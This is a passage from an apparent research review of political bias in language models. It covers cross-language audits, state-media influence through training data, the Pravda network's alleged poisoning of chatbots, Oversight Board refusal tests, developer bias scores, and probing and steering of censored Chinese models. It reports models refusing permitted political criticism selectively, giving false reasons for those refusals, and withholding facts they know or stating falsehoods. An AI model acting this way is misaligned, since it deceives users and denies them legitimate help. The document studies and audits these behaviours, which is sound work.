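### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested the prediction about language on commercial models. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that raters could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which question. They had publicly registered their plan in advance. On 70 questions about China, nine research assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

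A larger version used language models as judges and 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the judges preferred the answer given in Chinese in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The rate was higher for each company's larger model. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, which is a weakness, but correcting the results against a sample of human ratings changed them little.

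Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern, so the models were not simply more polite about every country in Chinese. But people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, for reasons unrelated to the Communist Party. The third study gives this explanation some support, because even the general web text made Llama more favourable. The explanation fits the results for Russia and North Korea less well. The judges preferred the Chinese answers about those countries in 53.5 to 77.8 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and country. Patriotism doesn't obviously explain warmth towards North Korea, but state media might. The effects of state media and ordinary opinion are hard to separate fully, because people in China form their opinions under censorship and post them on sites that delete some of them.

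The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek's R1, using the same language for both. R1 gave the more favourable answer on 99 per cent of the questions about China. The model therefore probably matters more than the language for a user who wants to avoid Beijing's line.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also found a language gap when it tested 11 chatbots on false claims, a narrower measure than favourable tone. It used ten claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, five about Taiwan and five aimed at the West, with three styles of prompt for each. It concluded that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to encounter Chinese false claims. The chatbots may have searched the web, so their training data need not be the cause.

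### Questions from real users

Researchers may write questions that nobody actually asks, so the fifth study repeated the language comparison with questions from real users. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for their transcripts, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese for every model tested.

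In a hand-labelled sample of WildChat conversations, 98 opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. Of those prompts, 46 asked the model to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. When the model writes a text for a user, any slant it has goes into work that carries the user's name, and readers may not know that a model was involved. Political prompts made up only an estimated 1.7 per cent of the Chinese-language conversations.

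### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the language gap, the gap should also appear in other countries and be larger where control is tighter. The sixth study covered 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the speakers of the national language live. Turkmen qualifies, for example, because most people who write it live under one government, but Spanish does not. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

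The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models tended to be slightly harsher in the national language. This fits earlier research that suggests competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news. The overall pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

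A correlation across 37 countries can't establish a cause. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer, and some of their languages have far less text online. The researchers checked whether languages such as Vietnamese or Tajik produce friendlier answers about any government. They found no such pattern in answers about the United States, but answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries. The theory doesn't directly predict this, although media in those countries may well carry friendly coverage of China.

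This study and the three on China complement each other. By itself, this one can't show how a government's influence would get into a model. The first three supply a mechanism, but only for one country, and only the third changes the training data and observes the effect. None of the studies compares two versions of a commercial model, one trained with state media and one without, and nobody outside the companies can make that pair.

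The influence may also extend beyond authoritarian governments. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues examined models' answers about national vaccine schedules and concluded that public health agencies can shape them too. They suspect an institution has the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. A small country's health ministry could meet those conditions as easily as a propaganda office.

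### Reruns on current models

The paper's audits used models released in 2023 and 2024, which were out of date by the time *Nature* published it. The team therefore repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put the results on the project's website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the 37 countries plus China, the correlation between press freedom and the language gap was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

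The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones. Some increase was likely, because larger models generally memorize more. But the comparison is not exact because the team changed the instructions for the newer models, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Without the change, some of them, notably Gemini, commented on the phrase in English instead of continuing it.

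The reruns also treat refusals differently. The original audits sent refusals to the judge like any other response, and they usually lost to real answers. The reruns drop every question that a model refused in either language. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in Chinese but refuses 20 of them in English, and its Chinese answer is more favourable on 48 of the other 80. The old method would give about 68 per cent and the new one gives 60. If the refusals were in Chinese instead, the old method would give about 48 per cent. According to *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the questions in one or both languages and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent, often citing a policy of non-interference when the question was about a leader outside China. In the 37-country test, *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5 per cent for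 GPT-5.5. The scores for models that refuse a lot therefore describe only the questions they answered in both languages.

A small language gap can also mislead. It may mean that a model is balanced in both languages, or that it favours the government in both. *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing nine models with each other as well as with themselves. It treats each model in each language as a player in a tournament, which makes 18 players, and gives each a strength $s$ such that

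$$P(i\text{ is judged more favourable than }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A player with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Comparing its Chinese answers with its English ones would have understated how much it favours China, because the English answers also repeated official phrases.

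Independent researchers have reason to repeat these tests. Several of the audited models also served as judges, although the main reruns averaged the verdicts of six judges. One of the paper's seven authors, Solomon Messing, accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper, and Google's Gemini is among the models in the reruns. The team discloses this and has published its code and data.

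### No order and no intent

If the researchers are right, a government can influence a foreign model without contacting its developer. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party office that directs the media, writes a script for Chinese newspaper readers. Newspapers print it, other websites copy parts of it, and a program that archives web pages saves the copies. Years later, an American company trains a model on the archive. The company wants a large amount of Chinese text, has no legal duty to please Beijing, and may never have heard of the article. Many of the scripts are older than ChatGPT, and the department didn't need to have language models in mind when it wrote them.

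State media don't depend on subscriptions and often leave their articles free to read. Independent publishers increasingly charge for theirs, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued to keep AI companies from using them. These publishers have good reason to restrict their work, but government writing then makes up a larger share of the text that remains free.

Rules that target deliberate bias, such as the American order on federal purchases, don't cover bias that enters through state-controlled media in the training data. Even the summaries of training data that some laws require might not help much, because most of the matching pages are on sites with no visible link to a government.

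Developers could eliminate the language gap, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers it. But Waight and colleagues warn that this would leave state media's influence in place. It would also remove outsiders' main method of detecting that influence.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

A government could use this route deliberately by filling the web with text meant for machines. Researchers and journalists have accused the "Pravda" network of doing so. This large group of websites republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages but attracts few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time, and attributed this to a deliberate effort to infect AI models.

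Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put questions to four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references mostly appeared in answers about obscure subjects with few reliable sources. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available sources explained most cases better than successful manipulation did.

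Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard started from false claims that the network had already spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to get a chatbot to write disinformation. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate what ordinary users see. The academic study is smaller and covers fewer chatbots, so the network may have had more success in cases it didn't test.

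Neither test shows that the network has changed any model's weights. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, the most likely explanation is that its search tool found the page that day. The developer could mostly fix this by blocking the site, but text that has already shaped the weights continues to have an effect until someone retrains the model. To show that the network had influenced the weights, researchers would need to run something like the phrase-completion test with web search switched off, using wording that appears only on Pravda sites.

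The two explanations are also compatible. An operator who wants chatbots to cite its pages would do well to write about subjects that lack reliable sources, where that strategy should work best. The academic finding therefore weakens the claim that the network has succeeded on a large scale, but reveals little about what the network's operators intended.

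## How models treat criticism of restrictive and free governments

The language gap that Waight and colleagues measured appears when people ask about a government in that country's own language. People who write in English can run into a different problem, because several models criticize some governments more readily than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of this. The Board is a panel of 20 outside experts that rules on what content Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow. Meta owns all three platforms and makes one of the models in the test.

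### The test

In March 2026 the Board sent requests about ten places to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) have laws against criticizing the authorities and actively enforce them. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, classes the first group as "not free" and the second as "free".

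For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It wrote seven request templates and sent every combination five times, for 14,000 requests. After technical failures, 13,524 responses remained.

The main finding came from two templates. One was a statement that there was a protest in the country, followed by a request for a flyer critiquing the target. The other was a request for a limerick satirizing the target. Three more were yes-or-no opinion questions, and the last two were requests for a justification of violence and a violent limerick.

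The Board accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional content filters switched off, so most refusals probably came from the models' own training. It also gave each model a short system prompt with instructions to follow the user's instructions exactly, which should have made refusals less likely. It sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia. The results describe the models, not the companies' chat apps. The Associated Press report *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) blurs this distinction by attributing the Claude results to "Anthropic's chatbot".

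The Board defined refusal more broadly than most of the studies so far. It counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it praised the target or stayed neutral, so its figures include some reframing. An automated classifier sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 97 per cent of a sample of 390.

### Differences between countries and models

On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. The figure for China was 45 per cent (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*).

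The Board also estimated the effect with a statistical model of this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta R+u_{\text{model}}+u_{\text{country}}+u_{\text{target}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a refusal, $R$ is 1 for a restrictive country and 0 for a permissive one, and the $u$ terms allow for refusal rates that differ between models, countries and targets. The estimate of $\beta$ was 2.16, which means the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries as for permissive ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is wide partly because there were only ten countries, and repeating each request five times does not increase that number. The raw averages give a ratio of only about 3.2 because they pool models that refuse often with models that never do.

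The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the share of flyer and poem requests that each of eight models refused. It uses exact version names, which the Board sometimes shortens, as when it calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Claude Sonnet 4".

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
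| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused roughly 55 per cent of requests even about permissive countries, judging by the Board's separate figures for Taiwan and the other four. The overall average implies that the two models missing from the table, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two-thirds of requests about restrictive countries.

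Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast treated all countries alike by writing every flyer and poem. They also refused the fewest requests involving violence, at 72 and 73 per cent, while the other eight models refused more than 90 per cent. A model can also be consistent while refusing some of the flyers and poems, as GPT-5.2 was. It refused about a quarter of them in both groups, and over 97 per cent of the violent requests.

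Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 per cent of those about the other permissive countries. For Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5 and 47.5 per cent. No Taiwanese law explains this, so some models must be reacting to something other than local restrictions on speech, perhaps the dispute over the island's status. (The Board's table for Taiwan seems to have six other models' names in the wrong rows, since it lists refusals by Gemini 3 Flash that the text says never happened.)

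### Opinions about supporting and protesting

The models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time in both groups of countries. Whether a model declined seems to depend more on its developer than on the country. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost always answered, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined.

When the models did answer, the odds that they recommended supporting the authorities were about an eighth as high for restrictive countries as for permissive ones. But the odds that they said there were no good reasons to join a protest were about 5.5 times as high for restrictive countries. Their answers on whether the authorities had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups.

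These two results look contradictory because the Board's scoring treats a "no" on protesting as approval of the government. The models' written reasoning suggests that in restrictive countries a "no" often reflects concern about risk instead. Of 232 answers advising against protests in those countries, 133 (57 per cent) came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12 per cent) for permissive countries. Someone who tells a friend not to demonstrate in Riyadh may have a low opinion of the Saudi government. Llama 4 Maverick advised against protesting in all five restrictive countries, but it never recommended supporting the authorities in any of them and often cited human rights.

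DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to explain as concern for the user. Both DeepSeek models always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities. Across all three opinion questions, V3.2 favoured the authorities in all 60 of its answers, and R1-0528 did so in 84 per cent of its 56 answers. R1-0528 favoured Turkey's authorities only 2 per cent of the time, although Turkey also punishes critics.

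The opinion results are weaker evidence than the results on flyers and poems. Models that usually decline contribute few answers, so most of the difference comes from a few models, mainly Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models on protest. The probability of seeing a difference this large by chance was 0.03 for support and 0.02 for protest. Both are above the threshold of about 0.017 set by a standard correction for testing three questions, while the result for flyers and poems, at about 0.0002, is well below it.

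### Reasons that do not match behaviour

Many refusals included an explanation. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write one flyer because it could not produce anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. DeepSeek V3.2 cited Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. Other replies cited a company policy against criticizing any political leader.

The Board could check that last explanation against what the same models wrote about other leaders. The table shows how many of five requested flyers each of three models produced.

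| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
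| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles, so it was not following such a rule. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote that it did not criticize world leaders, but it produced every flyer requested about six of them.

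The legal explanation fits somewhat better. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté in its reasoning for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings, and it refused to write nine of the ten flyers that named them. But it wrote all five flyers about Erdoğan, even though Turkey is in the restrictive group because it enforces such laws. If Gemini 3 Pro was applying a rule about local law, it did so inconsistently.

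A model produces its explanation for a refusal like any other text, by choosing likely next words. It cannot look up why its developer trained it as it did, and its training examples may have taught it to give a plausible reason after refusing. That reason may be correct, but testing it requires changing the circumstances it refers to and checking whether the model still refuses. The same caution applies to reasoning a model writes before answering.

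False explanations can also mislead users. Someone who is told that a model never criticizes leaders has no reason to suspect that the restriction is selective or to try another leader's name. Some replies gave no explanation at all. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, often wrote only "I can't help with that."

### What could cause the gap

The Board tested only outputs and does not claim to know the cause. It suggests that models may absorb some weak associations from training data, and that post-training is a more likely source of their consistent behaviour. *An Export We Don't Want*, a commentary by Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, adds that careless development could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

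The training data could be responsible. English text about the Thai monarchy often mentions arrests and prison sentences, so a model might learn to associate criticism of the king with trouble, much as state media can make a model more favourable to a government. But Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of requests about restrictive countries and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Two models from the same company and generation presumably share much of their data, so this difference counts against the explanation. A more direct test would use a model that has not been through post-training, where the developer has released one. Researchers could give the model the first lines of a flyer about each leader and see how it continues, and any gap between the leaders would have to come from the data.

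Safety training is another possible explanation. All six companies tell users not to break local laws, and developers commonly train models to avoid helping with illegal acts or putting people in danger. A model with this training might treat a flyer as harmful if it could send the user to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, which fits this explanation, as do the frequent mentions of risk.

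The wording of the flyer request makes this explanation more plausible. The Board argues that people demonstrating in Brisbane against China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from these models, even though their protest is legal in Australia. But the Board's request placed the protest inside the country concerned, for example in Thailand, and did not mention Australia. A model normally has only the text of the request to go on, and that text suggested that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok. Refusing may still be the wrong response, since people in Thailand have the same right to criticize their king, but it is not clear evidence that models apply Thai law to Australians. The limerick is a fairer test of that claim because it mentions no protest.

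Researchers could next change the location of the protest. If a model refuses to write a flyer about the Thai king for a rally in Bangkok but writes it for a rally in Brisbane, it is probably responding to legal or physical danger. If it refuses both, it is more likely responding to the person or the subject. To separate the effect of the law from that of the danger, researchers could add countries that have laws against insulting leaders but don't enforce them. The test should still include Taiwan, because local law alone doesn't explain how models respond there.

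The remaining possibility is a deliberate limit, such as a list of leaders a company has decided to protect, whether at a government's request or to avoid trouble. A list of names would probably produce more refusals for "Xi Jinping" than for "the President of China". The Board included both kinds of target but did not compare their refusal rates, so its existing data could provide a first check. Even a clear difference would not show who asked for the limit, but disclosing government requests, as the Board recommends, might.

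More than one of these causes may contribute, and they may differ between models. DeepSeek has to comply with Chinese rules, so a refusal to criticize Xi could easily have a different cause in its models than in Claude.

### Funding and reception

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research and that the Board also commissioned an outside review from Duco Advisors, a consulting firm. The results give little reason to suspect favouritism, since Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had one of the largest gaps. However, the Board has an institutional interest in the conclusion. In his commentary, Suzor calls for continuous oversight of AI companies by independent experts, which is the kind of service the Board provides to Meta.

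A more serious weakness is that the main finding comes from only two prompts, each a single sentence with different names filled in. A request for a critical newspaper column, or for a speech to a foreign parliament, might have produced a different gap. The Board acknowledges that it used few prompts and that models change often. All ten models are now at least several months old.

Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* article, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Tang also got no immediate replies.

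Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, compared the study favourably with a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026. The commission is concerned about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons, but Calvert objects that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. The Board does have data, but they don't show anyone's intentions, which are the commission's main concern.

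### Anthropic's even-handedness score

Some of the same developers publish tests on which their models look politically neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) rates Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 per cent for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 per cent. The Board tested the same two Claude models.

The evaluation uses pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as one from a Democratic and one from a Republican perspective on healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the project's public code repository, the designers built the set from tasks and topics. There are nine types of task, such as persuasive essays and jokes, and 150 topics, which gives 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two responses in each pair are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three paragraphs for one side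 and a few bullet points for the other would count against the model. The score is in effect

$$E=\frac{\text{pairs judged even-handed}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 94 per cent corresponds to about 1,269 of the 1,350 pairs. Separate scores measure refusals and how often responses acknowledge opposing views.

Anthropic states that it mainly tested current American politics and did not assess international contexts. Its pairs compare political sides within the same country, while the Board's requests repeat the same task for different countries. A model that wrote equally good arguments for both American parties but refused every flyer about Xi Jinping would score 100 per cent on Anthropic's test, because none of its pairs would include a request for such a flyer.

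The refusal rates also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent of the requests in Anthropic's test and 16 per cent of the Board's requests about permissive countries. For Opus 4.1, the figures were 5 per cent and roughly 55 per cent. The character traits Anthropic has trained Claude models on include not writing rhetoric that could serve as political advertising or propaganda. That could explain a general reluctance to write protest flyers, but it isn't specific to any country, so it can't by itself explain why Sonnet wrote flyers about Trump and not about Xi. The Claude models in Anthropic's test also had the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes an instruction to be balanced on political subjects, while the Board used its own one-line prompt.

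Anthropic designed this test, used its own model as the main judge and published the results for its own products. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude, at 97 and 96 per cent. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 66. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 judge some of the pairs, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. The two judges disagreed most about Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The Board would have counted many such responses as refusals.

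Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. Better balance between opposing political views doesn't show whether a model has become more willing to criticize the Thai king.

### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

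Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored up to 0.107 and 0.138 respectively. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same test.

The topics come from American party platforms and cultural disputes, and all the questions are in US English. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias occur in other regions, but gives no figures by country. A model could therefore get a good score while treating foreign governments very differently from one another. The evaluation also does not count refusals that are justified under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. If the judge accepted danger to the user as a valid reason, a refusal to write a flyer about the Saudi crown prince would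 not raise the bias score.

For GPT-5.2 there is little conflict to explain, because the Board found almost no gap between restrictive and permissive countries. But OpenAI's test would not have detected a gap if one existed.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so this figure would be small even if bias were common in political answers. If 0.2 per cent of responses were political and one in twenty of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01 per cent.

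Developers already have the tools to test for the kind of gap the Board described. Anthropic has published its prompts and its instructions for the judge, so developers could write new pairs that make the same request about two countries, such as a flyer against Trump and a flyer against Xi, and score them the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five flyers against Trump and none against Xi, so it would fail every such pair.

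## Looking inside models for suppressed knowledge and bias

Most of the tests so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Such a test can show that a model won't write a flyer against Xi Jinping, but usually not whether a model lacks the facts it leaves out or has learned to withhold them. It can also miss a bias that different wording would have revealed. When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can also examine the internal computations that produce its answers.

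### Weights, probes and steering vectors

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, and it uses the same ones whether the subject is cooking or Tibet. Training spreads each fact over many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts. A reader could therefore learn nothing about the model's political biases from a printout of the weights.

Activations are easier to work with because they depend on the text. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word. Sentences with something in common tend to produce similar activations, so researchers can collect them from two groups of texts and look for a consistent difference.

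A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is false, from a weighted sum of its activations:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n+b)}}$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations, and researchers choose the probe's weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit labelled examples. The result $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is false. Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's weights were 0.5 and −1 with $b=0.5$. The sum would be 1, and $p$ would be about 73 per cent.

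A steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, A and B. Researchers add some multiple of it to the activations while the model is running and see how the answer changes:

$$v=\bar h_A-\bar h_B\qquad\qquad h'=h+\lambda v$$

If activations average (4, 1) for texts about women and (2, 1) for texts about men, the vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding $\lambda$ times this vector to activations of (3, 5) gives (4, 5) when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and (2, 5) when it is −0.5. The model then finishes its calculation from the altered activations.

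A probe can detect information that the model never uses in its answer. Steering tests whether the information affects the output, but a large steering strength $\lambda$ can produce activations that no real text would, which makes the effects harder to interpret.

### Facts that censored models withhold

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a March 2026 paper, applies both tools to Chinese models. Its researchers wanted a more realistic test than models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret.

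The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, COVID and Xi Jinping. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept 100 questions with low accuracy scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They scored a falsehood lower than a refusal, so the selection favours questions that the model answers wrongly over questions that it declines. The results don't show how often the model is wrong about these topics in general.

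To build a set of reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into separate facts. They dropped facts that appeared fewer than three times and used Gemini 3 Flash to check the rest. More than 1,500 facts remained, or about 17 per question. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember the 1989 protests, the facts included candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. An error shared by both American models could still count as a fact.

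Gemini 3 Flash then compared ten answers to each question with the list. On average, an answer from Qwen3-32B stated 45 per cent of the facts, and 37 per cent of the model's answers contradicted at least one fact. Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images, stated an average of 14 per cent of the facts, and 45 per cent contradicted at least one.

The models' varying answers are the first sign that they have the missing knowledge. When asked repeatedly about Uyghurs, Qwen3-32B usually gave false answers but sometimes gave an accurate one. Over ten answers, it stated 69 per cent of the facts more often than it contradicted them.

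Retraining the models on general examples of honesty, unrelated to China, provides stronger evidence. After this training, the share of the facts that the smaller model gave over ten answers rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have had them. Examples written by the censored models generally worked better than those written by American models, which suggests that the knowledge did not come from the American models.

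Other methods changed the input or the activations. Steering Qwen3-32B towards honesty, for instance, raised its share from 69 to 85 per cent. The researchers also tried the two best input-only methods on three much larger models. The table shows each model's results over ten answers per question, using the method that recovered the most facts from that model.

| Model | Facts stated normally | Facts stated with the best method | Facts still contradicted |
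|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 73% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 26% | 92% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 80% | 7% |

DeepSeek's model normally gave about a quarter of the facts, yet it could supply nearly all of them. This is good evidence that missing training data is not the main reason for its poor answers on these questions. An auditor can use this test to confirm that a model contains a fact, but not that it lacks one, because a fact the test fails to draw out may be well suppressed.

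No method removed all the falsehoods. With the best method on this measure, 17 per cent of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted at least one fact, compared with 4 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's. One method cut the smaller model's rate from 45 to 15 per cent, but its answers then stated only 9 per cent of the facts, which left few chances to contradict one. Some of the remaining errors may also come from gaps in knowledge, since a small model learns fewer facts than a large one.

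### Detecting false answers

The researchers also tested whether the censored models could recognize their own false answers. In one version, they presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they asked the model whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements. They compared these methods with a linear probe and with GPT-4.1 mini as an outside judge.

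| Method | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 90% | 6% | 99% | 6% |
| Same model, told the answer was another's | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| Same model, asked about its last answer | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| Linear probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |

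A detector can catch every falsehood by flagging everything, so the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers as if they were another model's, it flagged 80.9 per cent of the false ones and passed 91.7 per cent of the truthful ones, a balanced accuracy of 86.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 per cent and the probe 71.3 per cent. A censored model can thus judge fairly well whether its own answers to users are true.

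Asking a model whether its answers contain errors is less reliable. The smaller model reported errors in 52 per cent of its truthful answers and only 21 per cent of its false ones, so an auditor who trusted its reports would have done worse than chance. The figure for truthful answers is uncertain because there were few of them, apparently about 31. The researchers also excluded answers on which their measures of truth disagreed. These are probably the hardest to judge, so accuracy on all answers would likely be lower.

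The probe learned from 306 pairs of examples. In one pair, the model makes the same true statement, that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe may therefore have learned to detect when a model is supposed to mislead, rather than when its statement is false. Either would be useful for detecting censorship.

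The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers. At that threshold, it flagged 43 per cent of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers about censored subjects, possibly because it also reacts to sensitive subjects. An auditor who calibrated the probe on everyday conversation would greatly overestimate how often the model was misleading users about Chinese politics.

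### Vectors for refusal

A steering vector can also represent a tendency to refuse. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, built one for each of eight open-weight models by comparing activations on requests the model was likely to refuse with those on requests it was likely to answer. Adding the vector to Google's Gemma-2B raised its average probability of refusing a harmless request from 1 to 100 per cent. A request's position along the vector also correlates with the model's probability of refusing, so an auditor could use it to detect when a model came close to refusing a request, even if it answered.

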